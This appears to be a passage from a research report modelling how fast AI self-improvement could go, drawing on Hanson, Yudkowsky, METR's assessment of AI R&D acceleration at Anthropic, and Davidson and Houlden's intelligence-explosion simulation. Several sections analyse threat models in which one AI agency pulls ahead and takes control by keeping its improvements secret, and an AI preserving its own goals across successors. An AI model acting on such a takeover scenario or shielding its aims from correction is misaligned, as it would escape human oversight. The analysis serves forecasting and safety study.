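
### When trade beats self-improvement

Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, extends Bostrom's model to an AI that can also trade. It divides its effort between improving its own software, S, and earning money to buy hardware, H. In the general version, its intelligence depends on S^u · H^v, where u and v measure how much each input contributes. The best share of effort for software is:

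u ÷ (u + v)

Suppose an AI's intelligence equals S^u · H^v, where S is its software and H is its hardware. If u is 0.6 and v is 0.4, the AI spends 60 per cent of its effort on software and 40 per cent on earning money to buy hardware. In this model the split does not depend on the price of hardware, and it stays the same if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's work earns steadily more. Intelligence grows exponentially when u and v add up to 1, grows more slowly when they add up to less, and becomes infinite in a finite time when they add up to more.

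Suppose that with this split the AI doubles its intelligence every year. An AI that started with the same software and hardware but did not trade would be 1.8 times as intelligent after one year, instead of twice. After ten years it would be 13 times as intelligent as when it started, while the trading AI would be 1,024 times as intelligent. Both improve at the same rate at first because the returns on software and hardware start out equal. The AI that does not trade then falls behind as its fixed hardware becomes the scarce input.

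Many writers expect self-improvement to leave one AI in control because its advantages compound. Hoffman points out that this requires self-improvement to be the AI's fastest way to improve. If an AI can improve faster by trading, its progress depends partly on the rest of the economy. It could still pull ahead if it did most of its work on software and kept the results secret. If projects instead shared or licensed their algorithms, anyone could assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable, which would make a single winner unlikely.

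### Can one agency outgrow the world?

Few organisations produce most of what they use. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far an organisation can be from this point. If Google made its search 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, it would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and its next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

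Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could escape this dependence in a series of blog posts in 2008, which they later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones.

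Yudkowsky agreed with every item on Hanson's list of conditions that widen a leader's advantage, such as a few crucial design choices, or narrow it, such as leaked information and shared standards. He added to the list how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this largely explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's tools helped his staff with their work but could not redesign their brains.

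In his later report, Yudkowsky argues that knowledge crosses borders, which keeps the country with the most knowledge from pulling further and further ahead. China could grow by about 8 per cent a year while Australia grew by 3 per cent, because China was cheaply importing what others had already discovered. But chimpanzees could not import the genetic changes that improved human brains, so they fell further behind. The leading AI's advantage will compound if designs differ so much that other systems cannot use its improvements, but if designs are similar, laggards can copy them.

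A leading agency has more reason to keep a discovery secret the faster it is growing. Suppose an agency owns 1 per cent of the world's AI capacity and finds a way to make any AI 1 per cent more productive. Using the method itself adds 1 per cent to its output. If everyone else pays half of what they gain, selling the method brings in nearly 50 times as much. But if the agency's capability doubles every week and the payment takes 13 weeks to arrive, the agency will be more than 8,000 times as capable by then, and the money will add almost nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a trick that produces superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery, which no agency would sell to a rival with different goals.

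Growth rates also determine how much advantage a lead gives. An agency seven days ahead of its nearest rival is about 2 per cent more capable if both double their capability every seven months, but 128 times as capable if both double it every day. Yudkowsky says he expects one project to pull away mainly because he expects high returns on reinvestment, so it would be circular for him to use the prospect of a single winner as evidence that the returns are high.

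Hanson still considers such an outcome unlikely. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he notes that it is rare for a single advance to be very large, for a technology to improve many abilities at once, or for one project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. A commenter replied that self-improvement could link the first two, since a system able to improve itself might make sudden, broad gains. If the three were independent and each had a one in ten chance, they would occur together in one of 1,000 cases. If a large advance always brought broad improvement, the chance would be one in 100. Hanson also writes, in a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, that recent machine-learning systems seem close to one another in ability and are improving gradually.

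This is evidence about how far ahead real projects are likely to get, but the fastest possible agency could both trade and improve itself privately. It could buy chips from specialists, read everything others publish, and reinvest its own discoveries immediately. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* quotes Seb Krier's view that most innovations come from cooperation and competition rather than a lone genius. A large agency could reproduce some of this internally by having separate teams of copies work on the same problem, although copies that think alike might miss ideas an outsider would have.

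Again, how long the outside world matters depends on how fast the agency grows. If the agency starts at a hundredth of the size of the rest of the economy, and the rest of the economy doubles every year, the agency will catch up in 6.6 years if it doubles every six months, but in a little over seven months if it doubles every month. Until then, specialists elsewhere do most of the world's work, and the agency would lose a lot by cutting itself off from them.

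### Opportunities that nobody has listed

All these calculations include only the ways of improving that people already know. Yudkowsky argues that a more intelligent agency would find others, as people in the twentieth century found technologies that nobody in the nineteenth had foreseen. Some of these new options would be terrible investments, but the agency would take only the good ones, so unknown opportunities should raise estimates of what it can achieve.

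The effect can be large even when most ideas fail. Suppose there are ten untested methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of doubling the pace of research and a 90 per cent chance of being useless. An agency that tests all ten has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, so a forecast that omits them all will probably be too low.

Searching also uses resources. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that each gain in intelligence may make the next discovery take more resources. If a discovery would take more than it returns, a rational agent would do better to use the intelligence it already has. Even an agency that turns down every bad investment could meet an obstacle it didn't know about. Yudkowsky himself notes that modern physics revealed restrictions unknown in the nineteenth century, such as the speed of light as a limit on travel.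 A similar surprise in chip manufacturing or software research would slow the agency's improvement.

Yudkowsky's deeper worry is that his own argument seems impossible to defeat, because someone can answer any proposed limit by saying that a superintelligence might find a way around it. The argument would therefore sound equally convincing in a world with no unknown opportunities, and he knows of no good way to discover that one lives in such a world. He also denies that unknown opportunities make it certain that a mind slightly smarter than a human could take over the universe in five seconds. They are a good reason to leave room above any estimate of the maximum rate, but a forecaster can't use them to work out how much.

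### Checking the successor

An agency that replaces itself with a better version needs to know that the new version works. Suppose each round of improvement normally raises capability by 10 per cent, but one successor in 20 has a hidden flaw that halves capability instead. Without checks, capability doubles about every 12 rounds on average. If the agency finds and discards the flawed successors, capability doubles in fewer than eight rounds. Checking therefore speeds up growth as long as it lengthens each round by less than about 60 per cent.

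The agency also has reason to check that its successor keeps its aims. Yudkowsky argues that agents with almost any goal will avoid changing their code in ways that would alter their goals, because a successor with different goals would stop working towards the original ones. An agency that cared only about improving quickly would still need a successor that wanted to improve. Even a 1 per cent chance of the aims changing in each round leaves only a 37 per cent chance that they survive 100 rounds. To raise that to 99 per cent, the agency would have to cut the risk per round to about 0.01 per cent.

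Yudkowsky suggests that an AI whose developers want it to remain safe for people might have to prove each change correct before making it. He expects this to add a long delay and significantly handicap the project against less careful competitors. The delay would be shorter if the AI could show that a whole class of changes cannot cause catastrophic errors, because it could then make those changes freely.

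Part of this delay comes from a wish to go slowly. An AI that could adequately check its own changes, but waits until its programmers have understood every one, is improving more slowly than it could. This report excludes such waiting, but it counts tests that catch broken successors and checks that the agency needs to preserve its own aims. The boundary between the two kinds of delay is not sharp, because it depends on how much risk to its aims the agency will accept. An agency that insists on near-certainty will improve more slowly than one that tolerates a 1 per cent risk per round, even if both are trying to improve as fast as they can.

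Checks of a fixed length matter most when rounds are short, as with Anthropic's 14-day wait. The agency could check many changes together or start the next round before the checks finish, at the risk of discarding the work. Better AI would also speed up checks that consist of reasoning about code. It would speed up tests less if the new system has to work for weeks before a flaw appears, so these tests could set a minimum length for each round even after training becomes very fast.

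## How strong the feedback is in today's laboratories

Human researchers at every AI company still choose the projects and step in when an AI system goes wrong, so the speed of these companies does not measure the highest rate at which a rational agency could improve itself. But the companies' records can be used to test what most of the models assume about how much research speeds up when the AI that helps with it improves.

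### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues made a tentative calibration of this link in September 2026. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Acceleration sustains itself in their model if three quantities multiply to more than 1:

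return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × gain in ECI from better algorithms > 1

They put the first quantity, the returns ratio r, at about 1. They estimate the third at about 6.5 by comparing models' scores with the logarithm of their training compute. At that value, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2). Given these two values, the second quantity has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

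At the threshold, each doubling of A raises research effort just enough to stop the next doubling from taking longer than the last. If A doubles, the AI gains 4.5 points, and at 15 per cent a point this roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough when r is 1.

Nobody has measured the gain per point directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the period since coding agents appeared. When Anthropic released Claude Code alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies did not show conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. On these figures, doubling A raises research effort by about 48 per cent instead of 100 per cent, and the three quantities multiply to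 0.56.

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and it covers only people's work, which is one part of research. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the earlier estimates based on spending, and σ is 1, four times as much labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. The estimate also combines figures for different AI models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the gain up to Opus 4.8.

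The estimate is an average over the 16 points, so it could also be too low for the newest models. If productivity rose from two to four times its original level over just the last 4.5 points, each of those points would have brought a gain of about 15 per cent, and the loop would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

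The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 10 per cent if r is 1.5 and rises to 31 per cent if r is 0.5. The figure of 6.5 assumes that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equal increase in training compute. If some algorithms help only in larger training runs, an agency with a fixed number of chips would gain fewer points from them and need a higher return on each point.

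Laboratory budgets offer a way to check the survey. If a laboratory divides its budget well, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of the budget spent on running AI systems, multiplied by γ, a measure of how much one point is worth compared with running more copies. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point is worth about as much as 16 to 35 per cent more copies. For the gain to be 9 per cent a point, the share spent on running AI would have to be between 29 and 58 per cent of the research budget. For the gain to reach the threshold, that share would have to be at least half. No laboratory publishes this figure, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If so, either the survey overstates the gain or the 2023 estimates are out of date.

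### How much AI helps researchers

Other evidence on the fourfold figure is mixed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI speeds up the company's work about as much as if its staff worked 1.55 times as fast. It also predicts that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

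METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR's previous research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

The amount of code engineers ship can be measured without relying on opinions. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put a similar figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This result holds only if a line of code is as useful as it was before AI wrote so much of it. If AI systems write longer programs to do the same job, the true gain is smaller. Kwa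 notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The table applies each figure to the 16 points in the calibration, as if it described all research effort rather than labour alone.

| How much AI multiplies research | Gain per ECI point | Product of the three quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research) | 3% | 0.18 |
| 2 times (Kwa's lower bound) | 4% | 0.28 |
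| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 8 times (if research grew as much as code) | 13% | 0.84 |

None of these averages reaches the threshold of 1, even if research has grown as much as the amount of code. But if r were 1.5 instead of 1, the last figure would rise to about 1.27.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether a laboratory's models are improving faster than before. METR did this for Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the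 use of AI. METR took no payment, but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the central finding that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

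The estimate depends heavily on which models the analyst includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders who can test only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

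When METR included models from all developers, however, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Across all METR's analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

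Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the faster progress METR measured may not extend to messier tasks that a program or a language model can't grade. This matters less for algorithm research, much of which has a measurable result, than for choosing research projects or working outside software. Infobae reports another of METR's caveats, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast.

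### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that Anthropic's progress did not speed up because training compute began to grow faster. If so, the other sources of progress, taken together, must have sped up by more than the total did. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 4- to 5-fold a year in training compute and threefold a year in algorithmic efficiency. With an elasticity of 6.5, compute would add about ten ECI points a year and algorithmic efficiency about seven. If the total then rises from 17 to 32 points a year while compute still adds ten, better algorithms and data have to add 22, about three times as many as before. These are industry figures rather than Anthropic's own, but they show how the overall rate of progress could double while research speeds up by much more.

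METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

In informal Slack polls, staff reported a much larger effect. Users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this is double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, a real doubling of research effort would put the loop above the 15 per cent threshold. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Someone who writes a training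 program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

METR's interviews suggest that the gain comes mainly from AI assisting people rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. It found no evidence of a serious shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This matters for the dispute about experiments, because a severe shortage should already be slowing a company whose researchers have so much more help. However, METR is not confident in its conclusion, and it changed its mind about these limits several times as it received more detailed information.

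A doubled pace does not by itself show that the feedback is above the threshold. Suppose a new AI system quadruples research effort and then never improves. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress immediately becomes 2.3 times as fast, but by the time A has quadrupled, rising difficulty has cut this to 1.15 times the original pace. Comparing one year with the period before it cannot distinguish a one-off gain like this from feedback that will keep growing. Anthropic's staff and computing power also grew over the year, so its record does not show what AI would achieve with fixed outside inputs.

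### The withheld evidence

Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. It also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

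In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

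METR's judgement deserves more weight than the company's claims because METR saw the data and had no financial stake in the result. But readers have to trust that judgement, and the METR staff who wrote it did not agree on everything. The assessment is also not entirely independent of the calibration, because Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill both work at METR.

### Has AI doubled the pace?

In September 2026, Anthropic stated that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's finding two months later of an acceleration of about two is consistent with this, because METR's figure covers every cause, whereas Anthropic's statement concerns only sustained acceleration due to AI. METR estimated that AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, which puts AI's contribution at 1.7 to 1.8 times, just below two. METR also had data on models that finished training in September and October.

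The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", one of the warning signs in its safety policy. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was already close in August. In its public report, it said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

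The margins of error are so wide that 1.8 and 2 are practically the same result. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Whether it has matters little for the growth model, because the threshold is set by a safety policy. A laboratory could cross it with feedback too weak to sustain acceleration, or have strong feedback and still be below 2 because the process has only just begun.

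### What laboratories count as automated

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude carries out. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it under human supervision. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own role would affect the whole index. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of tasks but completed none autonomously.

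Automating a large share of tasks can speed up research only modestly. In Tadepalli's formula, if AI fully took over 26 per cent of research tasks and people concentrated on the rest, total research could rise at most 1.35-fold with σ at 0, or about 2.2-fold with σ at 0.61. AI help with the other tasks would add to this gain, but people still spend some time supervising the tasks Claude leads.

OpenAI similarly announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people give directions and set priorities. This result, too, is the company's own measurement. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI researcher that can advance the field.

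OpenAI's data on individual tasks show how much supervision the intern needs. Naam reports that the company's models succeeded without human help on 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 per cent of the time only at tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and that limit was no higher in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time at METR coding tasks that take people three hours.

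Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. OpenAI's figure also counts a task as assisted whenever a person stepped in, and a busy researcher may do so to save time even when the model would eventually have succeeded. Still, an agency that had to complete months of research without help would need to be far more reliable. If it succeeds at 86 per cent of short tasks and cannot detect its failures, it has a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row.

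### Engineering and open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on whole projects instead. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ended similarly. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the failures fit the pattern in which AI does well once someone has decided what to optimise.

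Cunningham and colleagues collect other results with the same pattern. On optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. One study found that reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, while another found weaknesses in both choosing and carrying out research. But AI's judgement may be improving. When Anthropic compared Claude with its researchers on decisions about what to do next, models from 2025 did better half of the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time.

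If execution comes to take almost no effort while judgement stays scarce, growth will probably speed up, then slow once the laboratory has used up the improvements it can identify with a clear score. An agency with better judgement could keep the feedback strong for longer, so a limit on today's laboratories may not apply to it.

### Losses in the loop

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff. He argues that recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each model brings a larger improvement than the last, and that growing friction doesn't slow the process. He accepts that AI will become central to developing AI, but thinks that adding more agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste. He expects the trend, in hindsight, to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

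Lambert's first source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but that does not always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires balancing many measures at once. Lambert estimates that in the last stages of training, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

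In the growth model, such a loss weakens the feedback just as a weakness elsewhere in the loop would. If r is 1.2, growth still accelerates when 10 per cent of every proportional gain fails to improve the AI's research, but not when 30 per cent does. The model already accounts for Allen's point about rising difficulty through β, so counting it again as friction would underestimate the speed of growth.

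METR's result is evidence against a straight line, at least on Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic's ECI scores have risen faster than the old line, and because the ECI is a logarithmic scale, even that line meant exponential growth in effective compute. Lambert can answer that benchmarks measure exactly the narrow improvement he expects. The best test between the two views would be progress on tasks without a clear score, but METR has no comparable measure for those.

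Naam goes further and calculates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very rapidly and far surpass people in mathematics, games and parts of programming, where a computer can check the answers. He also expects AI to improve itself autonomously one day, but thinks it will still face diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough.

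The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a much smaller gap. With their survey figure, the loop needs to be only 1.8 times stronger, but with Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, it would need to be 5.6 times stronger, which is within Naam's range. How far today's laboratories are from the threshold therefore depends mostly on how much AI really helps researchers, which nobody has measured well.

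Sceptical guesses about that quantity have recently proved too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These errors are a reason to doubt that the loop will stay several times too weak for long, especially if each new model helps researchers more than the last, though they do not show that the loop's strength is close to 1.

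## How far and how fast a full run could go

A full run begins when AI does all the research, and it lasts until improvement stalls. Its length depends on how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over, how the pace changes as software improves, and how many doublings are left before software reaches a ceiling.

Suppose software doubled every D months under human researchers, and AI makes research f times as fast. The first doubling then takes D/f. If each later doubling takes q times as long as the one before, and there is room for N doublings, then:

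length of the run = (D/f) · (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

If q is 1, the length is N · D/f. With D at three months, f at 8 and N at 44, the run takes 6.7 months if each doubling is 5 per cent shorter than the last, 16.5 months if all are equal, and 4.7 years if each is 5 per cent longer. In the first case, the run would take only 7.5 months even with no ceiling, so a higher ceiling lets the agency go further without taking much longer. In the last case, the final doubling alone takes three months, and each further doubling would take longer.

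### The best software for a given computer

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives the most explicit estimate of how much more efficient AI software could become. Their run starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that each think 30 times as fast. They assume training such a system takes about 10^28 operations. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, so AI could become about 10,000 times as efficient, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), before it matched the brain. They allow for a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

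The brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. It has about 10^14 connections and, by the scaling rules for language models, far too little experience to train them all well. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a smaller network with more data could learn as much with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden add several other possible gains:

| Possible advantage over the brain | Guessed gain in learning efficiency |
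|---|---|
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| The best of human variation in one mind | 3 to 10 times |
| Closer coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The physical constraints include slow signals and connections that can each adjust only to what happens near them. Together, the gains total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

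Readers challenged the upper figures when Davidson posted the work on LessWrong as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. One asked why better learning algorithms should add at most a factor of 30, rather than 300 or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed various people and asked reviewers to check their guesses. He agreed that this item, which covers every improvement nobody has listed, is especially ungrounded, and that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range.

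Davidson's main defence was that ten orders of magnitude is already more than machine learning has ever achieved. The largest gain in training efficiency that Epoch had confidently measured was about two orders of magnitude. Another commenter pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. The commenter also noted that Epoch had measured how much less computation researchers needed to match an old model, which probably leaves less room for gains than building a better model with the same computation. Davidson accepted that this weakens the case against a very high ceiling.

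The lower end of the estimate is better supported than the upper end, because the brain is an existing learner whose computation researchers can roughly estimate. The argument doesn't rule out a ceiling far above 16 orders of magnitude.

### Data, chips and energy

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several limits that might stall an agency long before it found the best possible software. Even the best neural network may use computing power much less efficiently than some other kind of system would. Missing training data could also hold back some skills, however efficient the algorithms became. For example, manufacturing chips requires knowledge that nobody has written down.

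Davidson called data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about the subject. Another source of data as convenient as the internet is unlikely to appear, but the internet was not designed to teach practical skills, and a tailored curriculum might teach them much better. Nobody has a figure for the limit that data puts on improvement, and that limit probably differs by skill.

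Hardware has a ceiling that physics makes easier to estimate. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least this much energy:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Davidson uses this limit to estimate, roughly, that a computer could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. He estimates that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10^13 per joule, which is slightly better than today's chips. The brain is therefore about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the limit allows.

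His figure allows only about a dozen erasures per operation. A processor that erased a thousand bits per operation would reach the limit less than four orders of magnitude above the brain. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that limit. But Ord notes that even a perfect silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and an agency would then need a new kind of hardware to keep improving.

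Total computation also depends on how much energy the agency can collect. The Sun radiates about 4 × 10^26 watts, some 20 trillion times what humanity uses. An industry that doubled every year would take 44 years to grow that much. After that, growth would depend on reaching other stars. At a constant speed of expansion, the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, so after a century it would be growing by only 3 per cent a year. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe effective compute increasing by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Physics therefore allows an enormous run, but the speed at which the agency can build would limit most of the growth in hardware.

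### What more thought cannot do quickly

Even a perfect reasoner would have to wait for experiments. Ord notes that it could also lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so each equal extension of a forecast requires multiplying the precision of the measurements by the same factor. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster would make better use of the measurements, but the errors would still grow exponentially.

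Such problems limit what an agency can do with its intelligence more than how fast it gains intelligence. An agency doesn't have to forecast the weather to find a better training method. But because of these problems, a run that reaches the best possible algorithms may not reach omniscience, and different runs may end at different levels.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden hold computing power fixed and let AI do all the research. They assume that nobody pauses to understand the results, check safety or take legal advice. They combine thinking and experiments with σ at 1. In the notation used so far, with α for the weight of thinking, each doubling takes 2^(β − αλ) times as long as the one before. Their central values are 0.5 for α, which weights thinking and experiments equally, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. The plain returns ratio λ/β is then 2.4, but growth accelerates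 only if αλ/β is above 1, and here it is 1.2.

One more rule accounts for the ceiling. Each doubling lowers this effective r by the same amount, until r reaches zero when no improvement is left.

The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software research at the start | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Effective r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
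| Room before the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effective parallel returns (αλ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimates of the initial speed-up come from several methods. Five AI researchers guessed how much such systems would speed up overall AI progress, and their average guess implies a tenfold speed-up in software progress. When they guessed the gain from each source separately, the combined speed-up was 28-fold. A third estimate, of 21-fold, is based on researchers' belief that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their computing power.

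The growth equation gives a 15-fold speedup in progress. Having thirty times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think thirty times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central value of 8 because weaker AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

The simulation yields these probabilities, which they advise readers to take to one significant figure at most:

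| Overall AI progress, at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that half of overall AI progress normally comes from more computing power. Fitting three years of overall progress into one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3 model. Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major paradigm shift, because software would need room to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude.

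### One run by hand

For their central values, Davidson and Houlden assume that software recently doubled every three months, which is faster than the growth of training efficiency alone because it includes gains in ability. An eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to 11 days. At four doublings per year, the 11 years of progress before the ceiling equal 44 doublings, and r falls by 0.027 with each one.

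| Doublings completed | Effective r | Length of the next doubling | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 10 days | 2.7 months |
| 16 | 0.76 | 12 days | 5.5 months |
| 20 | 0.65 | 17 days | 7.3 months |
| 24 | 0.55 | 29 days | 10.0 months |
| 26 | 0.49 | 41 days | 12.0 months |
| 30 | 0.38 | 115 days | 20.0 months |

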